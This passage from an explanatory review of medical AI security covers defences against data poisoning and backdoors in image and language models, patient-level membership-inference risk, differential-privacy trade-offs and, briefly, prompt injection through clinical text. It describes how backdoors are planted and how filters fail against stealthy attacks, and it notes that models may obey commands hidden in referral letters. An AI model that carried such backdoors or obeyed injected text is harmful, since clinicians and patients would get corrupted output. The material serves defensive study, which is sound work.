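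SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses as few as 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on a separate collection turns every image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar each training image is to each of the 22. It then calculates

suspicion = Σ exp(τ × similarity to each poisoned reference) ÷ Σ exp(τ × similarity to each reference of either kind),

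and removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. The constant τ controls how much the closest references dominate. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned references and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned reference then carries 13.5 times the weight of a clean one, so the suspicion is 26.9/46.9, or 0.57, and the software removes the image. If the similarity to the poisoned references were 0.85, the suspicion would be 0.41 and the image would stay.

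Han and colleagues tested the defence SAGE on CIFAR-10 against attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one chosen photograph. On average, SAGE detected at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. The attacks' success rates, which ranged from 15% to 100% without the defence, fell to at most 5%. SAGE removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training images, and between a third and a half of those were clean. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks that left the poisoned images correctly labelled, reducing their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

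To use this method, a hospital would first need to find at least one poisoned image, which usually means it has already detected an attack. Han and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well on medical images, because its network was trained to measure similarity on everyday photographs.

### Outlier removal and trimmed regression

Developers who have no verified examples can look for records that don't fit with the rest. The Deep k-NN filter, for example, removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This can catch a pneumonia image that an attacker has labelled as clear. But in Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where all the labels were correct, the filter always found fewer than half of the poisoned images.

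Another filter, EPIC, removes images whose effect on training is unlike that of other images. EPIC and SAGE both lowered one attack's success rate to 5%, but EPIC discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training photographs, while SAGE discarded about 900. Evaluating a filter therefore requires knowing both the attack success rate and how much data the filter removed.

For models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, the classic defence is trimmed regression. Jagielski and colleagues introduced the best-known version, TRIM, in 2018. If a dosing dataset has 1,000 records and the developer suspects that 20 are false, TRIM fits the model to 980 records, calculates the prediction error for all 1,000, and refits the model to the 980 with the smallest errors. It repeats the last two steps until the selection stops changing. The method assumes that false records fit the model badly and that the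 developer knows roughly how many there are.

Attackers can undermine the first assumption by making each false record only slightly wrong and adding more of them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that balance damage against the risk of detection, using four datasets that included heart-disease records. TRIM and two similar filters mostly worked when the share of poisoned records was low and failed when it was high. With enough false records, the fitted model shifts so far towards them that genuine patients' records have the larger errors, and the filter starts to discard those records. In some cases the defended model performed worse than one with no defence. In a simple artificial example, TRIM failed when about 24% of the records were false, even though the researchers had given it the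 exact number of false records.

Their own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects records that fall outside a band around the prediction. Conflicting records widen the band, which makes the filter less likely to discard genuine patients. The developer doesn't have to guess how many records are false. BayesClean did better than most of the alternatives once more than 20% to 30% of the records were poisoned, which in the ten-hospital example would take at least two or three corrupt hospitals. At lower shares it was about as good as the older filters. Every defence protected neural networks less well than linear models.

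### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Other checks examine a network after training. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called activations, before it gives an answer. If a backdoor makes the network respond to a trigger instead of signs of disease, poisoned images may have different activations from clean images with the same label.

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, work as follows:

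1. The developer runs all the training images with one label, such as "clear", through the network and records their activations.
2. The software subtracts the average activations of that class from each image's activations.
3. It finds the direction in which the results vary most.
4. It scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and the developer inspects or removes the images with the highest scores.

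Activation clustering, also from 2018, starts with the same activations. It reduces them to a few dimensions, ten in Tamang's version, and divides each class into two groups of similar images. Because even a clean class is divided in two, the method flags the smaller group as poisoned only if it is much smaller than the other. Tamang's version flags it if it contains at most 35% of the class.

Tamang combined the two methods into a fused score, the average of an image's spectral rank within its class (from 0 to 1) and its clustering flag (0 or 1). He tested it on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest radiographs, and on CIFAR-10. He trained five models at each poisoning rate. The trigger was a bright 3 × 3 square near the corner of the image. On the radiographs, he added it to pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. In the table, AUC measures how well each score separates poisoned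 images from clean ones, not how well the model diagnoses.

| Training images | Share of all images poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Poisoned images that clustering found | Spectral AUC | Fused AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Chest radiographs | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| Chest radiographs | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
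| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On unpoisoned radiographs, clustering raised no false alarms in the five runs. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised none in three runs but flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in the other two. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the ten hospitals would have 3,000 clean radiographs to check.

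The fused score's advantage over spectral signatures on the radiographs comes partly from the scoring. Ranking images within each class gives the most unusual images in an unpoisoned class the same high ranks as the poisoned images. At 10% poisoning, a method that ranked every poisoned radiograph above every clean one in its class would have an AUC of only 0.90, almost exactly the value Tamang measured. Clustering alone found nearly all the poisoned images, and he does not claim that the fused score improves on it.

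At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, and both the clustering and spectral detectors failed. Half of the images in the target class were poisoned, so neither group was small enough for clustering to flag. Tamang does not explain why the spectral detector failed, but the even split may be the reason, because the detector scores each image by its squared distance from the class average. Suppose a class has 100 images, and the activation that varies most is 0 for clean images and 4 for poisoned ones. With 10 poisoned images, the average is 0.4, so clean images score 0.16 and poisoned ones 12.96. With 50, the average is 2 and every image scores 4, so the scores cannot separate poisoned images from clean ones.

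This weakness matters for rare diagnoses. If only 400 of the hospitals' 100,000 images carry a particular label, 250 added poisoned images with that label would make up 38% of the class. That is above the 35% limit, so the software would not flag them. Developers should inspect both groups in small classes instead of relying on a fixed limit.

The good results on radiographs come from a single-author preprint that used one medical dataset, 28 × 28 pixel images and an obvious trigger. Subtler attacks are harder to detect. Han and colleagues tested activation clustering against three backdoor attacks in which the poisoned images kept their correct labels and were chosen for maximum effect. The attacks still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time, almost the same rate as with no defence.

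### Repairing a trained model

If a hospital suspects that a finished model contains a backdoor, it can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible diagnosis, the developer searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that diagnosis for nearly every image. Making the model label nearly every radiograph "clear" might normally require altering thousands of pixels. If altering nine is enough, those nine probably resemble a trigger. The developer can then add the pattern to clean images with correct labels and train the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse is a well-known method of this kind. Han and colleagues report that it assumes about 1,000 verified clean images are available. A search for small patches may miss a faint trigger that covers the whole image.

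Pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images, because a backdoor may depend on those parts. It could also remove parts that respond only to a rare disease if the clean images include no examples of that disease.

Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to overwrite a backdoor. In one language-model experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the training data. A hospital that fine-tunes a suspect model therefore can't assume that the backdoor is gone, and without knowing the trigger it has no simple way to check.

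### Backdoors in the prompts of medical foundation models

Medical foundation models learn from large collections of images and text, and hospitals then adapt them to particular tasks. Prompt learning adapts a model without changing it, by training only a short sequence of numbers, the prompt, which the software places before the name of each diagnosis. Prompts are small and easy to share, so a hospital might download one from a public repository or pay a company to train one.

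In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in such prompts, using four foundation models and six datasets of chest radiographs and tissue slides. The attacker trains the prompt and the trigger together, using 32 images per class and poisoning 5% of them, or about three of the 64 images in a two-class task. So few are enough because the attacker controls the training, so the number isn't comparable with the 250 documents in the language-model study.

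Their defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images. It minimises

L(new prompt) − D(new prompt, suspect prompt),

where L is the error on the clean images and D is the average squared distance between the two prompts' representations of each diagnosis. The second term pushes the new prompt away from the representations that the attacker had matched to the trigger. Each row of the table averages three datasets.

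| Foundation model | Images | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after DePLe | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Chest radiographs | 99.4% | 19.2% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| BioMedCLIP | Chest radiographs | 99.8% | 42.6% | 61.5% | 59.0% |
| PLIP | Tissue slides | 97.1% | 34.9% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| QuiltNet | Tissue slides | 89.3% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 91.2% |

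Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, DePLe lowered the average backdoor success rate from 96% to 40%, with individual results ranging from 5% to 67%. Accuracy on clean images rose in nine combinations and fell in three, by at most 5.9 percentage points. Some of the remaining backdoor successes are ordinary errors, since a model that is right only 60% of the time will give some images the attacker's chosen diagnosis by mistake.

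Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four image filters, including blurring and JPEG compression. DePLe left the lowest backdoor success in nine of the 12 combinations. For QuiltNet on one set of tissue slides, JPEG compression left backdoor success at 60%, compared with 66% for DePLe, and gave slightly higher clean accuracy. They do not report backdoor success for the obvious alternative of discarding the suspect prompt and training a new one on the same clean images. They report only that DePLe's gain in clean accuracy disappears without the suspect prompt as a reference. They leave testing against attacks designed to defeat DePLe for future work.

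Activation clustering may be less useful against backdoored prompts. Khan and colleagues found that images with the trigger did not cluster together in the model's internal representation, probably because the prompt produces part of the backdoor's effect. Switching to another foundation model is not a reliable defence either. Backdoored prompts made for MedCLIP remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, although those made for BioMedCLIP transferred much less well to MedCLIP.

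### Rare diseases and minority patients

Filters that discard unusual records may also discard those of patients with rare diseases or from small groups. If 10% of the radiographs labelled "pneumonia" come from children and none are poisoned, activation clustering might still divide the class into adults and children. It would then flag all the children's radiographs because the smaller group is below the 35% limit. Something similar may explain the false alarms on CIFAR-10, where Tamang suggests that clustering sometimes picked out visual subgroups within a class.

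Trimmed regression has the same problem. If a developer configures TRIM for 2% false records and nobody has attacked, it will discard 2% of the genuine records. In a warfarin dataset, these would be the patients whose doses the model predicts worst, such as people who need unusually high or low doses.

In tests by Han and colleagues, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the reference set included clean examples from every class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the examples at random, which could leave some classes out. A hospital should therefore deliberately include rare diagnoses and small patient groups in its reference set, because a random sample of 22 radiographs would almost certainly miss them. The tests used CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in every class, so they can't show how many patients with rare diseases a filter would remove from hospital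 data.

Such groups are too small for the loss to show in overall accuracy, so the hospitals would have to count removals by diagnosis, age group and site, and test the model on each group before and after filtering.

A radiologist could also review flagged images before they are deleted. If a filter flagged 2% of 100,000 radiographs and each review took two minutes, the work would take about 67 hours. Review would restore many genuine rare cases to the training data, but also some clean-label poisoned images.

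## Laboratory tests of privacy protection on patient records

Poisoning filters tend to discard unusual records, which are also the ones a trained model is most likely to memorise and reveal. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk for each patient and found that the usual test for leakage hides it.

### Attack success for each patient

Membership inference works because models are often slightly more confident about records from their training data. Suppose an insurer submits a patient's radiograph to the pneumonia detector, which returns a 98% probability of pneumonia. The score may be high only because the case is obvious, so the insurer submits the same radiograph to other models, called reference models. If they return about 80%, the patient was probably in the detector's training data.

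Researchers usually test a privacy attack on one model and calculate a single AUC across all records. Suppose the attack has an AUC of 0.99 for 1% of patients and 0.50 for everyone else. The average is about 0.505, and a hospital that saw only that figure would conclude the attack was no better than guessing.

Knolle and colleagues used seven clinical datasets: two of chest radiographs and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency-department records. The datasets ranged in size from 16,523 skin photographs to 418,007 emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 of the models were trained on any given patient's data.

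For each record, they collected both groups' confidence in the correct diagnosis. They converted each confidence p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1 so that they roughly follow a bell curve. The attack AUC for that record is then

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the converted confidences. "In" marks the models trained on the record, and "out" marks the others. Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. The result is the chance that a model trained on the record has higher confidence on it than a model that wasn't.

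Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups. For a typical radiograph, the models trained on it average 2.2 (90% confidence) and the others average 2.1 (89%), which gives an AUC of 0.56. For an unusual radiograph, the averages are 2.2 and 0.4 (60%), and the AUC is 0.99.

A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because identifying one record is enough. Taking the highest of several estimates slightly exaggerates the risk. With 100 models in each group, the estimate of a true AUC of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the highest score among 18 mammograms might reach 0.57 by chance, but it would not reach 0.95.

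In every dataset, a small group of patients had attack AUCs close to 1 even though the overall AUC stayed close to 0.5. Knolle and colleagues found that the now-standard measure, overall attack success at a very low false-positive rate such as 1 in 10,000, did not adequately reveal these patients either. Some patients remained exposed when the attacker had only part of their record. Age, sex, main complaints and vital signs were sometimes enough to expose emergency patients, and one of the ECG's 12 leads was sometimes enough to expose heart patients.

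A real attacker would need far fewer than 200 models. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest radiograph models using a single downloaded reference model and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in this test came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals' images may explain some of that success. The attacker also needs at least part of the target's record, which rules out most strangers but not an insurer or an employer.

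### Larger models and smaller groups

Exposure rose steeply with model size on the skin photographs in the Fitzpatrick 17k dataset. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so Knolle and colleagues counted each photograph as a separate patient.

| Network | Image size in pixels | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
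| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The last, hundredfold increase came with more detailed images, not a larger design. Knolle and colleagues also trained every network with settings chosen for the smallest one, so better tuning might have reduced the exposure of the larger ones. But the larger models were much better at diagnosis on these photographs, so a hospital would have a reason to want them.

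On CheXpert, a collection of 224,313 chest radiographs, exposure also rose with model size but was generally lower. The transformers were less accurate at diagnosis there than the convolutional networks, so a hospital that chose a transformer would have accepted more exposure with no gain in accuracy.

Small patient groups were at higher risk. In the emergency records, Knolle and colleagues found that patients with Medicaid (US public insurance, mainly for people with low incomes) were about 2.3 times as common among the 1% of records with the highest attack AUCs as in the whole dataset. The ratio was 1.3 for Black patients and 1.2 for patients with cancer.

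The differences were larger among the mammograms. Images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts 8.6 times. The developers had trained the models only to estimate breast density, without information about tumours, so they would have had little reason to check whether women with suspicious findings were exposed. Most of the heavily overrepresented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but group size and exposure were only weakly to moderately correlated, so a hospital can't identify the exposed patients just by looking for small groups.

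### Patients with several records

Knolle and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy on the ECGs and mammograms. Patients' exposure fell as the privacy budget ε shrank. But at ε = 1, some patients had attack AUCs above the limit the guarantee implied.

This did not contradict the proof, because the guarantee covered one record at a time, while each patient's records were either all in a model's training data or all out of it. Women in the mammogram collection have about 18 images each on average, so ε = 1 per image becomes a much weaker ε = 18 per woman, which does not rule out near-certain identification.

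The violations appeared only at the strictest budget, probably because the limit at larger budgets is so loose that even patients with many records stay below it. Knolle and colleagues recommend applying the guarantee to all of a patient's records together. A hospital that tests a model also has to group records by patient. When the researchers divided the data by record in their first experiments, they underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

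### Accuracy lost to DP-SGD

Mohammadi and colleagues' scoping review of 74 studies shows how much the loss of accuracy varies. The table's eight rows come from seven studies, so they show the loss within each task but don't rank the tasks. Most of the studies used DP-SGD, but the ones on intensive-care monitoring and patient tables added noise in other ways.

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
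|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | AUC | 90% | 84% (ε = 0.5) | 87% (ε = 7.9) |
| Abdominal CT | AUC | 99.7% | 92% (ε = 0.5) | 99.3% (ε = 8) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | About 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Tissue slides | Accuracy | 82% | 81% (ε = 2.9) | 78% (ε = 10) |
| Recorded speech | Accuracy | 99% | 88% (ε = 0.9) | 95% (ε = 7.5) |
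| Intensive-care monitoring | Accuracy | 88% | 75% (ε = 2) | 78% (ε = 10) |
| Patient tables | AUC | About 98% | 70% (ε = 1) | 92% (ε = 10) |

On tissue slides, the model with weaker privacy was less accurate than the one with stronger privacy. Less noise shouldn't make a model worse, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance or tuning. Few of the studies tested several privacy budgets. More than a third of the studies that used alternatives to DP-SGD left out essential details such as ε, δ or the method of adding up the privacy loss.

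The first two rows come from *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024), which makes a strong case that the loss of accuracy from privacy protection can be small. The study used 193,311 radiologist-labelled chest radiographs from 45,016 patients at a German university hospital. Averaged over eight findings, the diagnostic AUC was 89.7% without privacy protection, 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29. Compared with the unprotected model, the model at ε = 7.9 would wrongly rank about two more of every 100 pairs of patients in which one has a finding and the other doesn't, and the model at ε = 0.29 would wrongly rank six or seven more.

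The guarantee covers each radiograph separately, but patients had more than four on average, so it is weaker for a whole patient. This matters less at ε = 0.29, where a patient with four images has a combined ε of 1.16 and an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can identify at most about 3% of such patients. At ε = 7.9, the combined ε is over 31, and the guarantee is useless for these patients.

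*Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) tested a much wider range of privacy budgets. The Matthews correlation in the table is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect classification, and a model can't raise it by always choosing the most common answer. The Dice score again measures the overlap between outlines.

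| Task | Dataset size | Measure | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε of a billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CT, MRI and ultrasound images | 1.3 million images | Matthews correlation | 71.8% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Finding skin lesions that need immediate treatment | 10,015 photographs | Matthews correlation | 51.7% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Outlining the liver | 131 CT scans | Dice | 91.6% | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% |
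| Outlining liver tumours | 131 CT scans | Dice | 28.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% |

The loss in performance nearly disappeared only at privacy budgets (ε) of a billion or more, which offer no meaningful guarantee against membership inference. Ziller and colleagues defend such budgets because they found that even this weak protection stopped attempts to reconstruct training images. They simulated an attack by a dishonest coordinator in federated learning who could choose the network's design and settings. Without differential privacy, they recovered nearly every image. At the budgets in the table's last column (a trillion for the largest dataset and a billion for the other two), they recovered none well enough to count as a success. Reconstructing a scan requires far more information than determining whether a patient's record was in the training data, so a small amount of noise can prevent it.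 But at ε = 10¹⁵ the noise was too weak, and they could recover 39% of the liver scans with an error of 10% or less.

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, and the published version, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), keeps that conclusion. They also consider membership inference of very low practical relevance, because the attacker must already have the patient's image. That view is reasonable for the ten hospitals' pneumonia detector but much less convincing for a model trained only on cancer patients, where membership reveals the diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, treat that case as a serious harm. A privacy budget of about a billion protects against copied images with little loss of accuracy, but the hospital should not present it as protection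 against identifying who took part. Ziller and colleagues also warn that future attacks could recover more.

### Why the losses differ

Small datasets need more noise for the same guarantee. If each training step uses 1,000 images from a dataset of 100,000, a given image is used in one step in 100. In a dataset of 2,000, it is used in half the steps, and each use leaks some information about it. Small datasets also often need more passes through the data. At ε = 1, the classifier trained on 1.3 million images lost about a tenth of its score, while the skin lesion classifier lost 70%.

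Pretraining reduces the performance lost to privacy protection because a network that already recognises ribs and heart outlines has less to learn from the protected patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues started with a network trained on 210,652 radiographs from another hospital's public collection. This improved their private models but made little difference to their ordinary ones, so the gap between them narrowed. Ziller and colleagues trained every model from scratch, arguing that everyday photographs are poor preparation for medical images and that pretraining on other patients' images could leak those patients' information instead.

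Models can stay accurate on easy tasks under strict privacy, even with little data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer, using CT scans from 1,625 patients and no pretraining. Its AUC was 99.7% without privacy, 99.3% at ε = 8 and 95.6% at about ε = 1. On the radiographs, privacy at ε = 7.9 lowered AUC by 1.6 points for fluid around the right lung and by 3.8 points for congestion. AUC tended to fall most for the findings that were hardest for the model trained without privacy (a correlation of 0.44), while the number of images showing each finding made no difference. But with only eight findings, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

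On the liver scans at ε = 8, the model kept 82% of its score for outlining the liver but only 11% for outlining tumours, which are much smaller and more varied. A hospital that checked only the liver outline would miss the loss on tumours, which matters most to patients.

Results can also conflict on the same data. In 2021, Ziller and colleagues reported that strict privacy barely reduced the accuracy of liver outlines on scans from the same public collection, with a Dice score of 94.3% at ε = 0.12 compared with 95.0% without privacy. The later study reported 42.8% at ε = 1 and treated each of the 131 three-dimensional scans as one record. If the earlier study counted each slice of a scan as a record, it had far more records to learn from, and its guarantee protected single slices instead of patients. The 2021 paper also reported that the AUC for detecting pneumonia in children fell from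 0.960 to 0.848 at ε = 0.52. Another team's ε therefore doesn't reliably predict how much performance a hospital would lose, so the hospital has to measure the loss on its own task.

### Gaps between patient groups

DP-SGD clips the largest gradients, which tend to come from unusual patients, so it could harm small groups most. The medical evidence on this is mixed and thin. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined the question, and three of them come from one research group.

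In the radiograph study, patients under 30 were the smallest age group and supplied less than 3% of the training images, but diagnostic AUC was highest for them at every privacy budget. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' radiographs are easier to read because the patients cooperate better during imaging and have fewer other illnesses.

Strict privacy protection widened the gap in AUC between the youngest and oldest patients. Without privacy protection, the AUC was 91.6% for patients under 30 and 88.2% for those aged 80 or over, a gap of about 3.5 points. At ε = 0.29, it was 86.5% and 81.3%, a gap of 5.2 points. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues judged fairness by comparing each group's accuracy with that of other patients. By this measure, the youngest group's lead grew from 4 points without privacy protection to about 7 at ε = 0.29, while the oldest group's disadvantage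 shrank from 2.7 points to 1.6. They concluded that privacy protection largely did not amplify discrimination.

Strict privacy also widened the accuracy gaps between patient groups on the pancreatic scans. Without privacy protection, accuracy in the second-oldest of four age groups was 0.3 points below that of the other patients. At ε = 0.29, it was 9.5 points below. That group had only 79 test patients, so 9.5 points is seven or eight people. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe a study of speech disorders in which privacy harmed some age groups more than others. Large gaps seem most likely with little data, no pretraining and a strict privacy budget, as in many rare-disease registries.

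Leaving out differential privacy can also disadvantage small groups, since Knolle and colleagues found that they were often the most exposed without it. Developers would have to report accuracy and attack success for each group at several privacy budgets to show which choice is fairer.

### Simulated harm from private warfarin dosing

A loss of five points of AUC doesn't show how patients are affected. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) examined how privacy protection affects outcomes for patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner that may fail to prevent strokes if the dose is too low and can cause severe bleeding if it is too high. The study is older than DP-SGD and is now mainly of historical interest.

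One study trained models on 2,644 patients to predict the right dose of a drug from age, height, weight, other medicines and two genes. It then tested whether an attacker who knows a patient's dose and background could learn the patient's genes. The attacker runs the model once for each possible gene variant and favours variants that are common and whose predicted dose is close to the real one. For one gene, this gave the right variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing. Differential privacy stopped the attack at privacy budgets of 1 or less.

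Fredrikson and colleagues then simulated a clinical trial. Each simulated patient received a starting dose from a private model, an ordinary model or the standard rule of 10 mg a day for everyone. A mathematical model of the body predicted how the patient's blood would respond over 90 days, while simulated clinic visits adjusted the dose. At budgets of 5 or less, the private models raised the risk of death and other harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard rule, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes. The private models reduced some risks at budgets of 20 or more, but at those budgets they no longer protected patients' genetic information.

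Newer methods might do better. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* tests a form of private regression on the same warfarin data and presents it as an improvement on one that Fredrikson and colleagues used.

Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy against a kind of leakage it isn't designed to prevent. Their attack on the ordinary model was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of what the attacker learned came from the real relationship between genes and dose, which any useful dosing model has to contain. A hospital that only wants to hide who was in the training data may therefore face a less severe trade-off between privacy and safety.

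### Cheaper measures

Hospitals can limit leakage without DP-SGD, but none of the alternatives comes with a guarantee, except for synthetic data produced with differential privacy.

The simplest defence is to round the model's answers. Suppose models trained on a typical patient's record give a confidence of 91% and other models give 89%. Rounding to the nearest 10% makes both answers 90%, and the attack fails. Rounding changes nothing for an unusual patient with confidences of 90% and 60%, so it helps least for the patients at greatest risk. It also prevents clinicians from telling a borderline case from a fairly clear one. Giving only the diagnosis, without a percentage, would hide even the larger difference as long as both answers were still "pneumonia". But if models get a patient's diagnosis right 90% of the time after training on the record and 20% of the time otherwise, the diagnosis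 alone is enough for the attack. An attacker who assumes that every correct answer means membership would catch 90% of the members and wrongly flag 20% of the others. Knolle and colleagues did not test either defence, so the size of the benefit on real records is uncertain.

Limiting the number of queries does little against this attack, which needs only one query about the target. An attacker who also needs answers about other patients for comparison can pass those queries off as ordinary use. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend query limits for models trained with differential privacy, reasoning that each query uses some of the privacy budget. That reasoning is wrong for a finished DP-SGD model, as another part of their review explains. It applies to systems that go back to the patients' records for each answer or add fresh noise to each prediction.

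Regularisation covers methods that discourage a model from fitting its training records too closely. Knolle and colleagues randomly shifted and flipped most of their training images, penalised large parameters and kept the version of each model that did best on new data. These methods are good practice anyway, have few drawbacks and may help explain why average attack success was so low, but some patients remained almost perfectly identifiable. Knolle and colleagues report no comparison with models trained without these methods, so their results don't show how much the methods helped.

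Using a smaller model greatly reduced the measured exposure on the skin photographs. With the smallest network, no patient had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more, but diagnostic performance was also lower. On the chest radiographs, the smaller networks were more accurate, so a hospital should check whether a large model performs better before accepting the extra exposure. A small model can still expose patients at lower levels of certainty, and its developers can't promise any individual that it won't.

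A generator is a model that learns from real patient records and produces synthetic ones, which researchers can use without handling the originals. It can still memorise records it was trained on, though, and Knolle and colleagues cite attacks that extracted complete training records from generators of text and images.

Training the generator with differential privacy limits this but lowers data quality. In one health-records study that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, the AUC fell from 80% without privacy to 68% at ε = 10 and 66% at ε = 1. The review also reports that generators based on private votes (the PATE method) produced more useful data than DP-SGD under strict privacy budgets, provided developers could divide the patients among several models.

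Synthetic data can also reveal more than a model built for one purpose. Fredrikson and colleagues compared private synthetic records with private regression models, and the synthetic records revealed significantly more about one of the two genes at every privacy budget. A regression model only has to preserve the relationships that predict the dose, while a synthetic dataset is meant to preserve relationships among all the columns, including those between a patient's background and genes. Knolle and colleagues expect that their patient-level test would need few changes to work on generators, but training hundreds of them would take far more computing than training hundreds of small diagnostic models.

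## Tests on language models that read clinical text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The pneumonia detector receives only an image, but a language model receives a single sequence that can include the hospital's standing instructions, a clinician's question, the patient's notes and retrieved documents. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data, so the model may follow a command that appears in a referral letter. Planting such a command is called prompt injection. Models that read images can also follow instructions written in an image.

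The training data is also harder to control. The ten hospitals can trace each radiograph to a scanner and a patient, but language models learn largely from text on the open web, where anyone can publish. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls expert screening of this text impractical and prohibitively expensive. A doctor reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,500 working years to read 100 billion tokens, or roughly 75 billion words.

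### False medical text in the training data

Alber and colleagues tested the effect of medical misinformation in training text in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They used the Pile, a popular collection of such text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles written by a language model. The model trained on this text produced 4.8% more harmful content. The team could produce such articles quickly, generating 150,000 in 24 hours.

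Measuring the false text as a share of the whole collection understates the attack. If one token in 10,000 concerns vaccines, the collection has 10 million tokens on the subject, and the attacker has replaced a tenth of them. More true text about vaccines should weaken this attack, though extra clean text did not weaken the 250-document backdoors.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. A likely reason is that medical benchmarks consist mainly of exam questions from all areas of medicine. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and poisoning makes the model get two more of them wrong, its score falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also don't test what a model would write in reply to a worried parent.

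Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". In this kind of check, software breaks an answer into similar links and flags any that the graph doesn't support. Their version caught 91.9% of harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

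The second figure depends on how common harmful responses were in the test. If half the test responses were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, a service in which 1% of responses are harmful would have about 2,200 flags for every 10,000 responses, only 92 of them correct. Clinicians would soon start ignoring the warnings.

The graph also needs constant updating. The software will flag correct advice about a new drug until someone adds the drug to the graph, and it will accept a withdrawn recommendation until someone removes it. Even with a current graph, the software can't determine whether a true statement suits a particular patient. For example, thalidomide treats multiple myeloma, but it causes severe birth defects if taken during pregnancy.

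### Tests of prompt injection

Poisoning has to happen before or during training, while prompt injection only requires text that the model will read during use. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing risk for systems that retrieve documents or operate other software.

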